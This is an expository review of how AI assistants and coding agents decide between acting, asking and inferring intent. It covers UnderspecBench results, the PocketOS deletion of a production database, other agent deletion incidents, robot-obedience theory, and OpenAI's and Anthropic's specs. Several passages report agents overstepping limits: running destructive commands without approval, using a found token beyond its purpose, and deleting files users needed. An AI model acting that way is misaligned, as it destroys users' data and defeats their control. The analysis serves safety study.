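On factual questions, scores of 10 and 5 become odds of 2 to 1, but the odds would be about 148 to 1 if a designer treated the scores as log-likelihoods and exponentiated them. The scale is also too coarse for high stakes. To be 99.99% sure of backup-2, as a permanent deletion required earlier, an assistant that divides scores by their total would have to score backup-3 at 0.001 against a 10 for backup-2. A model that scores in whole or half points would have to round that to zero. Stated probabilities were reasonably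 well calibrated for animals in Dong and colleagues' tests, but less so for diseases, where mistakes do the most harm.

The main results in all five papers come from simulated users, who may answer better than people do. Wrong answers make a question less valuable. If one person in ten gives the wrong answer about dairy, the information is worth 0.096 instead of 0.14, so an assistant that expects perfect answers would ask a question that costs 0.1 even though it is no longer worth asking.

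Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an inattentive user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did as well as or better than the alternatives, and kept most of its lead in further tests with even less attentive users. But these replies only withheld information and didn't mislead the assistant as a wrong answer would. Li and colleagues unintentionally came closer to testing wrong answers when they replaced the simulated user in training with a weaker model. They checked eight conversations by hand, and the weaker model's answers matched its supposed intention in only one. Asked which expense it meant, for example, it named research and development when the right answer was selling and administrative costs. The CIGAsk model trained on such replies asked about 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%, and its answers got worse.

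## Coding agents given incomplete operations instructions

Developers now let coding agents run commands on live systems, where a wrong guess can destroy a company's data. A coding agent is a language model that proposes a command, receives the result from the surrounding software, and repeats this until it marks the job as finished. It normally has no explicit rule like REVOIR's for choosing between acting and asking, so the choice depends on the model's training and the surrounding software.

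Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents choose when an instruction is incomplete. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each job on a documented incident (such as the 2017 GitLab deletion), a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

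### One task in 32 wordings

For each task, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others from it by substituting phrases. They varied three things:

- **Clarity of the action** (four levels). The clearest wording states exactly what to do. Vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is in production, meaning that real users depend on it.
- **Certainty of the target** (four levels). The clearest wording gives one object its full name. The vaguest uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
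- **How far damage could spread** (two levels). The wording places the operation either in a contained area or on a shared or production system, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

Two invented instructions illustrate the extremes for the task of deleting an old branch:

- Clearest: "In my test repository, delete the branch login-draft, which I've already merged. Leave the other branches alone."
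- Vaguest: "The production repository that all the teams share needs some attention. Sort out the old one."

The 32 versions of each task differed only in wording; the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. Each agent worked in an isolated container, with nobody approving its commands. A script then compared the system's state before and after the run, and checked the differences against a hand-written list of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone. A run was a safe success if the agent did the intended job and nothing more. If an agent acted but the run was not a safe success, it had touched a wrong target, exceeded the necessary scope (for instance, by using a needlessly destructive command), or both.

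### What a vague target does

The table shows results for runs in which the agent acted, pooled over five combinations of model and software.

| Wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named in full | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action stated in full | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest action | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
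| Contained operation | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Far-reaching operation | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The paper's headline violation rate of 55.8% to 67.8% is also a share of only the runs in which the agent acted, although it appears in the abstract as a share of runs. Across all runs, the rate is 27% to 46%.

Out of 1,000 instructions with a named target, about 480 led to a safe success, 230 to a violation and 290 to no action. With the vaguest target, the figures were about 50, 545 and 405. The agents held back more often when the target was vague, but not nearly often enough to make up for the missing information.

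The 8.6% is a poor estimate of how often agents would understand real users. Someone who types "the old one" usually expects the phrase to be enough, because one object is obviously old or has just come up in conversation. Ji and colleagues produced the phrase by substitution, so nobody chose it to identify the right object, and it gives little evidence of which object that is. If four objects fit, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and about 25% of these runs avoided touching a wrong object. It is more informative that agents acted on 59.5% of the instructions with the vaguest target, even though those instructions gave them little evidence of which object was meant.

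### Little extra caution when more is at stake

Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained operations and 64.0% of runs on far-reaching ones. The rule from the LookOut example is that the more harm a mistake would do, the surer an agent should be before acting without asking. Suppose a right action scores 1 and asking first subtracts 0.1. If a wrong action in a test area loses 1, the agent needs to be 95% sure. If the same mistake in production loses 99, it needs to be 99.9% sure. An agent whose confidence is the same in both places, and lies between those two figures, should therefore act in the test area and ask in production.

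If the agents followed this rule, a drop of 1.5 points would mean that their confidence hardly ever fell in that range, so they were nearly always either almost certain or clearly unsure. But only about 43% of their actions were safe successes, so if they were almost certain when they acted, they were badly overconfident. Otherwise, they had doubts but gave little weight to the harm. With the vaguest targets, acting was better than doing nothing only if a wrong action did less than a tenth as much harm as a right one did good.

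UnderspecBench did not record the agents' confidence, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives a reason to suspect overconfidence. It disputes the common assumption that a coding model will give varying answers to a vague prompt. With the ambiguous database questions, models often chose the same reading every time. When that happens, checking for disagreement between samples will not detect any uncertainty to weigh against the harm.

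Some agents did register doubt, however. Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 acted in 65.3% of runs when the target was named in full and 36.4% when it was described most vaguely. That agent seems more likely to have neglected the harm than to have missed the doubt. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 82.9% and 81.3% of runs under the same two conditions, so it either noticed little doubt or ignored it.

The pooled figures also somewhat understate the agents' caution with far-reaching operations because, judging from the averages, DeepSeek-v4 appears to have supplied over two-fifths of the runs. If all five combinations count equally, the rate of action falls from 58.0% for contained operations to 55.9% for far-reaching ones. The largest drop for any one combination was 5 points. Claude Code with Haiku asked questions in 42.0% of runs on contained operations and 47.1% on far-reaching ones. Ji and colleagues call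 this flat, but the difference is probably not due to chance, though it is small given how much a sandbox differs from a production system.

The results by task type support the same conclusion. On infrastructure tasks, such as raising a processor quota or silencing alerts, 77.2% of all runs exceeded the necessary scope and 12.6% were safe successes. No run can be both, so agents acted in at least 89.8% of these runs, compared with about 65% overall. For tasks that control deployment and traffic, the minimum is 76.4%. These operations are the closest to live services, where changing one shared setting can affect many users. However, this comparison is less clean than the one between wordings because the tasks also differ in what they leave uncertain.

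### Other reasons for the flat response

The damage cue may have been too weak. It had only two levels and appeared only in the instruction. The files and services were the same whether the user described them as a test area or as production, so an agent that inspected them might reasonably have trusted what it saw over the user's description.

The four levels for clarity of action also varied the danger somewhat, because they added hints that the system was in production as they removed context. Between the second and third levels, Haiku's rate of action fell from 57.8% to 34.2% in Claude Code and from 60.9% to 30.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. If the hints caused this drop, Haiku does respond to danger when the wording makes it prominent enough. But the lost context could also explain the drop, and Haiku's rate rose again at the vaguest level, where Ji and colleagues suggest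 it had nothing concrete left to ask about.

Permission settings could also explain why the agents acted so often. The researchers ran every agent in a mode that executes commands without confirmation, and a user who chooses that mode has arguably accepted some risk. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, which may mean that most requests are sound or that people have stopped reading them. But the setting was the same for contained and far-reaching operations, so it can't explain why agents acted almost equally often in both. Even an agent that expects no reply should stop more readily as the potential harm grows, because doing nothing becomes the better choice.

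The models may also have been too limited. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are their makers' small models. DeepSeek-v4 is not labeled as one, yet it responded least of the three to a vague target, and its rate of action hardly changed with the damage cue (83.1% and 83.0%).

The scoring probably exaggerates the violations somewhat. Each script accepts one correct action, so an agent that found another defensible solution could fail. Asking a question counts as neither a success nor a violation, even when asking is best. *The tests passed. The patch still guessed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the opposite scoring choice. In nine runs on a coding request that left one boundary undefined, five agents asked about it, as the benchmark required. The other four changed the code without asking and passed every test. The post counts these four runs as departures from the required policy,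 but adds that asking first was a rule of the benchmark and might not suit every deployment.

Strict scoring can lower the rate of safe success. It has much less effect on whether an agent acted at all, so it doesn't explain why agents acted at nearly equal rates on contained and far-reaching operations.

### Who asks

How often an agent asked depended on both the model and the software that ran it. Here, Claude Code and Codex each ran models made by their own developers.

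| Model | Software | Acted | Asked a question | Stopped without asking | Violations among runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 48.4% | 44.5% | 7.1% | 55.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 47.7% | 38.3% | 14.0% | 58.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 48.1% | 31.8% | 20.1% | 67.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 57.5% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 83.0% | 1.7% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

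In OpenCode, Haiku asked more than 20 times as often as DeepSeek-v4. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after writing a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it, but they did not test this.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in OpenCode than in Codex but committed violations about as often, in 32.2% of runs compared with 32.6%. The extra questions replaced silent stops and safe successes, with safe successes falling from 25.3% to 15.5% of runs. Asking more often reduces harm only if the agent asks in the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

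Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, which is some sign that they chose the right subject to ask about. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target suggests an obvious question ("Which branch?"), whereas danger alone leaves no particular fact to ask for. That may describe how the models behave, but it doesn't justify it, because when the branch is already in doubt, greater danger makes the same question more valuable.

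*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark and found that software had a larger effect. Its 500 tasks are harmless requests that an agent can complete properly but can easily take too far. In one, the user asks for help tidying a folder that contains two project files, two pieces of junk and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

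Across the benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%, averaged over models), so its caution did not visibly reduce task completion. However, its overstepping rates exclude runs that timed out, which may make them look too low.

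Stating the limits of a task makes agents overstep less often, but how much less is uncertain. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks with and without a paragraph describing what the user had agreed to. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8%, and GLM-4.6's from 0% to 17.1%. But when the researchers varied four other features of the tasks at the same time, GLM-4.6's increase shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A person who checked a sample of 50 runs also found that about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had marked as overstepping were false alarms, all from one type of task.

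*SNARE* (2026) reports that agents took unauthorised extra actions on 19.5% of harmless tasks, across 20 combinations of software and model. It searches for scenarios that bring out this behaviour, so its figure would overstate the rate in ordinary work.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Published accounts from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and its cloud provider, Railway, agree on the central events. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's API. The command took effect immediately and had no undo, whereas the same deletion in the web dashboard had a 48-hour delay. Railway has since recovered the data and added the delay to the API.

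Much of the rest comes from Crane, who writes in a post on X, reproduced by Readwise, that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains without knowing that it could also delete stored data. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the command deleted them too, and the newest backup he could recover at the time was three months old. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. He says it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit an obstacle and deleted a volume to get past it. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

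The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence and doesn't establish what led to the command, because a language model can write a plausible account of its mistake from the conversation alone. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, when Crane asked why it had run the command, the agent replied that it had guessed a deletion in staging would not affect production, and had not checked. It also admitted breaking an explicit instruction never to run destructive commands without approval.

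Ji and colleagues present the incident as a case of underspecification because the instruction did not enforce the limit to staging. But Crane's account suggests that the agent had enough information to know he did not want production data deleted, if the task was confined to staging and a standing rule prohibited unapproved deletions. The agent's mistake resembles that of the GitLab engineer who wiped the wrong server, since both apparently had an acceptable goal and a false belief about what the command would affect. An agent could assign correct probabilities to everything a user might mean and still make this mistake. To avoid it, the agent would have had to check which systems used the volume, or name the volume and ask for permission to delete it.

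### Later incidents and stronger models

Similar accidents have continued with newer models. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an error with junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. In both cases, the problem was what a command would affect. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

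Ji and colleagues cite a case in which a man asked Claude to "organize" his wife's computer and it erased her family photos. A misunderstanding about meaning seems more likely here, because "organize" can include throwing things away, though few people would want it to. These incidents don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because deletions that go as intended rarely make the news.

The tests above provide little evidence about the strongest current models. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues' test with flawed database questions, in which Claude Opus 5.5 noticed about half the flaws without a warning. A wrong query in that test did no damage, so the result doesn't show whether such models become more careful when a mistake would do damage.

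Ji and colleagues recommend training models to ask when the target is unclear. Another proposed remedy is to use multi-agent systems that decide when to ask, which *Ask or Assume?* (2026) found to be well calibrated. Safeguards can also be placed outside the model, such as Railway's 48-hour delay.

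## Whether to follow the words or the inferred intention

An assistant that infers what its user wants will sometimes reach a conclusion that contradicts a clear command. If it can't ask, it has to follow either the words or its own conclusion. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses this choice mathematically. It opens with the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

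### A person who gives imperfect orders

In the model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each outcome is worth. Every action has features, such as the price and duration of a flight, and the person's preferences are weights on those features. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Better orders are more likely, but mistakes happen:

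P(order | preferences) ∝ exp(value of the ordered action / β)

With β close to zero, the person always orders the best action. With a very large β, the orders are almost random. (CLIPS used the same kind of formula for a person's movements, except that its β multiplied instead of dividing.)

An obedient robot carries out every order, while an inferring robot treats all the orders so far as evidence of the person's preferences and takes the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues proved that if the inferring robot has the right prior and the right model of the person's mistakes, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, because it can still obey when obeying is the best option. It does better unless the person always gives the best order.

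Suppose a person always prefers the same one of two drinks but orders the wrong one a fifth of the time. An obedient robot serves the right drink 80% of the time. After hearing five orders, a robot that serves whichever drink the person has ordered more often is right 94% of the time. In Milli and colleagues' model, the less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by inferring the person's preference, though it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

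### What the proof takes for granted

Now suppose a different person wants coffee on four days in five and tea on the fifth, in no particular pattern, and always orders the drink they want. The robot hears the same mixture of orders as before, but the obedient robot is right every day, while the inferring robot, having settled on coffee, is right 80% of the time. The robot cannot tell from the orders which of the two people it is serving. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that preferences stay fixed and that the robot knows every feature they depend on.

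The model also assumes that the reward depends on what the robot does and not on whether it obeyed, so it leaves out any harm to a person who hates being overruled.

The model treats a person's mistakes as bad choices rather than slips. The robot receives the order without error and infers what would be best for the person, which may not be what the person meant. Someone who orders a third coffee at midnight does mean it, so bringing decaf overrules their decision. Correcting "backup-2" to "backup-3" for a user who hit the wrong key gives them what they meant to ask for, but the model has to represent both cases with the same formula.

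This formula fits slips badly because it predicts that very harmful errors are extremely rare. If the right command is worth 1, the wrong one −20, and β is 2, the wrong command has a probability of about one in 36,000. But a finger can slip from 3 to 2 regardless of which backup is valuable, so a typist's error rate may stay near one in 1,000. People probably do take more care with dangerous commands, but a robot that relied on this formula would be much too sure that a disastrous order was deliberate.

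### A robot with the wrong model

Milli and colleagues compared two robots that infer preferences from orders. The optimal robot combines the orders with a prior. The simpler one uses maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and chooses the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. They proved that the simpler robot will obey a first order as long as some set of preferences would make the ordered action the best one (given a generous limit on the size of the weights). It obeys any first order that another robot acting on inferred preferences would obey. The optimal robot may refuse even the first order if its prior is strong enough. In the backup example, an assistant that ignores the prior also ignores the conversation, so it deletes backup-2 as told.

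A proof shows that the simpler robot's best action stays the same even if it misjudges how reliable the person is, because all its estimated weights grow or shrink together. The proof does not extend to the optimal robot, which uses the person's reliability to decide how much the orders count relative to the prior. An assistant that thinks a typist confuses 2 and 3 once in 20 times will delete backup-3, and one that thinks the rate is one in 1,000 will delete backup-2. Without the conversation as evidence, either assistant would delete backup-2. But the proof covers only misjudging the amount of noise, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's real errors don't follow their formula.

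To study errors about what the person cares about, they simulated the simpler robot with ten possible actions and ten relevant features. When the robot lacked some of the features, it obeyed less often than it should have and could earn less reward than a blindly obedient robot. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than a robot with the right model would, but it still eventually reached the full advantage.

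Suppose a travel assistant considers only price and duration, and a user orders a flight that is slower and more expensive than another because it leaves from a nearer airport. If the assistant assumes that nobody wants to pay more or travel longer, it must conclude that the user made a mistake. A robot that considers too few features dismisses sensible orders in this way. With twenty more details about each flight, the assistant would probably find some preference that explains the order, but a robot that considers too many features gives people the benefit of the doubt even when they have made a mistake.

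Milli and colleagues built a check for whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the order, so frequent disagreement suggests that some are missing, in which case the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and equally well when none were missing.

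"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now any approximation should err on the side of obedience. The theorem favours inference only when the robot's model is correct, and a robot that models human preferences will almost certainly get some of them wrong. The simulated people erred exactly as the robot expected. With real people, the robot could also be wrong about how they err, which strengthens the case for caution. The robot also could not ask questions.

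### Lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a more formal kind of instruction, the reward function that a designer writes to score a robot's behaviour. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those three kinds of ground, imagining a training environment that contains only them. The robot later encounters lava. Her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into it.

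The alternative is to treat the written reward as an observation of the intended one:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

A larger β means a better designer. Combining this model of the designer with a prior gives a posterior over what Alice wanted. Her training environment had no lava, so a reward that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the reward she wrote. Her choice is therefore no evidence against such a penalty, and the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before it read her instructions.

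Being unsure doesn't necessarily make the robot careful. Suppose it thinks that crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava if that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible. On simulated maps where 5% of the ground was lava, it entered the lava less often than a literal robot did. The advantage was harder to get when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

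A drawback of planning for the worst, which the paper itself notes, is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A better prior could provide some of the same caution. If the prior gives unfamiliar ground a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −100, its average value is about −9, so a robot that maximizes average reward will go around it without any special rule.

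The same reasoning applies to standing instructions in plain language. Leaving something out is evidence of what a person wants only if they had the alternative in mind. The missing "all" in "delete the log files" was informative because the user could easily have thought of adding it. But suppose a user tells an assistant to clear out any folder nobody has opened for a year, when the disk holds only downloads, and later copies the family photographs onto it. The instruction literally covers the photographs, but the user wrote it without them in mind, so the lack of an exemption isn't evidence of what the user wants.

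Two 2018 papers built on this idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards by treating each as an observation of the intended reward. This reduced the designers' work and gave better results. *Active Inverse Reward Design* makes explicit that the intended reward need not be one the designer could have written. Computer users are in the same position when no available command does exactly what they want.

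### The case for inference

An assistant that follows instructions literally carries out every slip, and in a noisy channel slips can outnumber the commands the user meant. In the voice version of the backup example, where the recogniser confuses "two" and "three" one time in 20, an assistant that obeys every "delete backup-2" it receives deletes the wrong backup 72% of the time.

Many requests can't be followed by their words alone. "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" has two literal readings, and "move the backup" doesn't name a destination. An assistant that refuses to infer anything can't carry out either one. The dispute is about commands like "delete backup-2", which are complete and clear but may be wrong.

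### The case for the words

People can learn what a literal system does. If a command does the same thing every time, a user can predict it, put it in a script, and trace a bad result to the line that caused it. An assistant that reinterprets commands based on the conversation may respond to the same command differently at different times, and the user can't see why.

An assistant that is too confident about what users want can also dismiss a clear order as a mistake. Suppose it puts the odds against anyone wanting backup-2 deleted at a billion to one. Each time the user types the command, those odds fall by a factor of 999, so they are about even after the third attempt, and the assistant deletes the backup only after the fourth. This assumes the assistant treats possible slips on different attempts as independent. If it thinks the user is repeating one mistake, it will need more attempts.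 If deleting backup-2 isn't on its list of possible intentions, it will never delete the backup, however often the user repeats the command.

Silent correction also hides the error from the person who made it. If an engineer mistakenly believes he is on the standby server and the assistant corrects his command without telling him, he will still believe it when he types the next one. Users also can't report a wrong correction if they don't know the assistant made one, and without those reports nobody can measure whether its probabilities are calibrated.

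These objections are much stronger against an assistant that silently replaces the words than against one that uses its inference to decide when to speak up.

### Asking when the words and the context disagree

The comparison in the table uses the original backup example, with a typist who hits the wrong digit one time in 1,000. It covers 100,000 users, 98% of whom want backup-3 deleted. It assumes that one user in 100 approves a confirmation without reading it, that asking a question counts as a loss of 0.1, and that each wrong deletion counts as a loss of 1,000, with 999 for the damage and 1 for the job left undone.

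| Policy | Questions | Wrong deletions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the words | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Follow the conversation whenever it disagrees | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Ask when the words and the conversation disagree | 2,096 | 3 | about 3,200 |
| Ask before every deletion | 100,000 | 1 | 11,000 |

The best policy here is to ask the user only when the words and the conversation disagree, and by far the worst is to act on the inferred intention without telling the user. Asking only about disagreements is better than asking every time because it avoids needless questions when the two agree. If a user types "delete backup-3" and the conversation also points to backup-3, the chance of a slip is only about one in 49,000, which is too low to justify a question even if the deletion is permanent.

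Asking about disagreements also works well when the model is wrong. Suppose the assistant has misread the conversations and users are as likely to want one backup deleted as the other. Following the conversation now deletes the wrong backup 50,000 times, while obeying the words still does so 100 times. Asking about disagreements leads to about 50 wrong deletions and 50,000 mostly pointless questions. With this approach, a bad model wastes people's time but can't cause the assistant to delete a file that the user didn't name, because the assistant follows the words unless the user changes them.

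When a mistake is easy to undo, the assistant can often disclose its doubt without stopping to ask. It could delete backup-2 and add, "The corrupt one, backup-3, is still there." DWIM printed a message about its corrections for much the same reason. But this works only if the best guess is likely enough to be right. In the voice example, the best guess, backup-3, has a 28% chance of being wrong. Even if a deletion can be undone without loss, guessing loses 0.28 on average, compared with 0.1 for asking a question.

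The policy has weaknesses. It needs somebody to answer, so an assistant working overnight may have to leave a risky step undone until morning. A user who sees even 50 pointless questions will start approving them without reading them. If the user and the assistant both wrongly think they are looking at the test server, asking which backup the user meant won't reveal the mistake.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

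OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, now comes close to this middle course. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI says that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't address. It still treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

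*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals most directly with obedience. The passage rejects both a model that follows instructions "only literally", because it fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the person's judgment with its own. GPT should consider how a user might respond to facts they have overlooked, and raise those facts where appropriate. For instance, someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But GPT shouldn't treat a prediction that the user will change their mind as an actual change of mind.

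GPT may infer what a user meant and warn a user who has chosen badly, but the choice remains the user's. This separates the two things that Milli and colleagues' formula combines. OpenAI had given a related reason in March 2026 for having models follow a chain of command. It argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

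Mowshowitz reports that when a question is ambiguous, GPT should cover all the readings if it can, ask for clarification as needed, and offer safer alternatives. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the new guidance on memories and other context. GPT should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when the payee's bank details have changed.

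The guidance that Mowshowitz and KIberblick report sets no probability at which GPT should ask. It uses the same two factors as the LookOut rule, doubt and how serious a mistake would be, but treats each as a separate reason to speak up, whereas the rule multiplies them. Taken strictly, the guidance would have GPT comment on a high-stakes action it has almost no doubt about, and on a trivial one that is vague. Separate reasons are easier to apply when the model's probabilities are unreliable, which they often are.

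Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that nearly any consideration would support, so they teach little about hard cases. The bill is one such example, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. A more useful example would show what the agent should do if the payee's details were the same but the bill were 30% higher than usual.

KIberblick also reports that preferences GPT infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. This rule protects users from the assistant that needs four attempts before it will delete backup-2. The rule doesn't settle the voice example, where the assistant has only a transcript that is wrong 72% of the time and must first work out what the user's instruction was. The advice to state an assumption or ask covers that case better than the ranking does.

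GPT must treat the consequences of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation. OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the move. The change makes sense for someone who is wiping a test machine on purpose, but a user can now remove the protection with one careless sentence.

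All of this describes only the behavior OpenAI wants from its models. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The coding agents in UnderspecBench, two of which ran an earlier OpenAI model, acted about as readily on production systems as in test areas.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

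*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user wants a paragraph shortened, for example, removing one word would be too literal and cutting the main argument would be too liberal. The principle doesn't specify how much worse one error is than the other, which depends on the request. Reading "tidy this folder" too liberally can do more harm than reading "shorten this" too liberally, because the user may lose the folder rather than a minute of their time.

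Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons to Claude and rely on judgment, while OpenAI relies more on stated principles and rules. Mowshowitz thinks the October update widened that difference. Anthropic acknowledges that firm rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps some for especially high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in. But it objects that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated or when a model follows them too rigidly.

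Choosing between a fixed rule and judgment to decide how to read a command involves nearly the same trade-off as choosing between the literal and inferred readings themselves, and the answer can vary by command. Judgment suits work on a paragraph, where many results are acceptable and the user can see which one they got. A rule suits permanent deletion better. If an assistant always confirms the exact name before permanently deleting something, users know what to expect, and a tester can check that it does so without knowing what the user meant.
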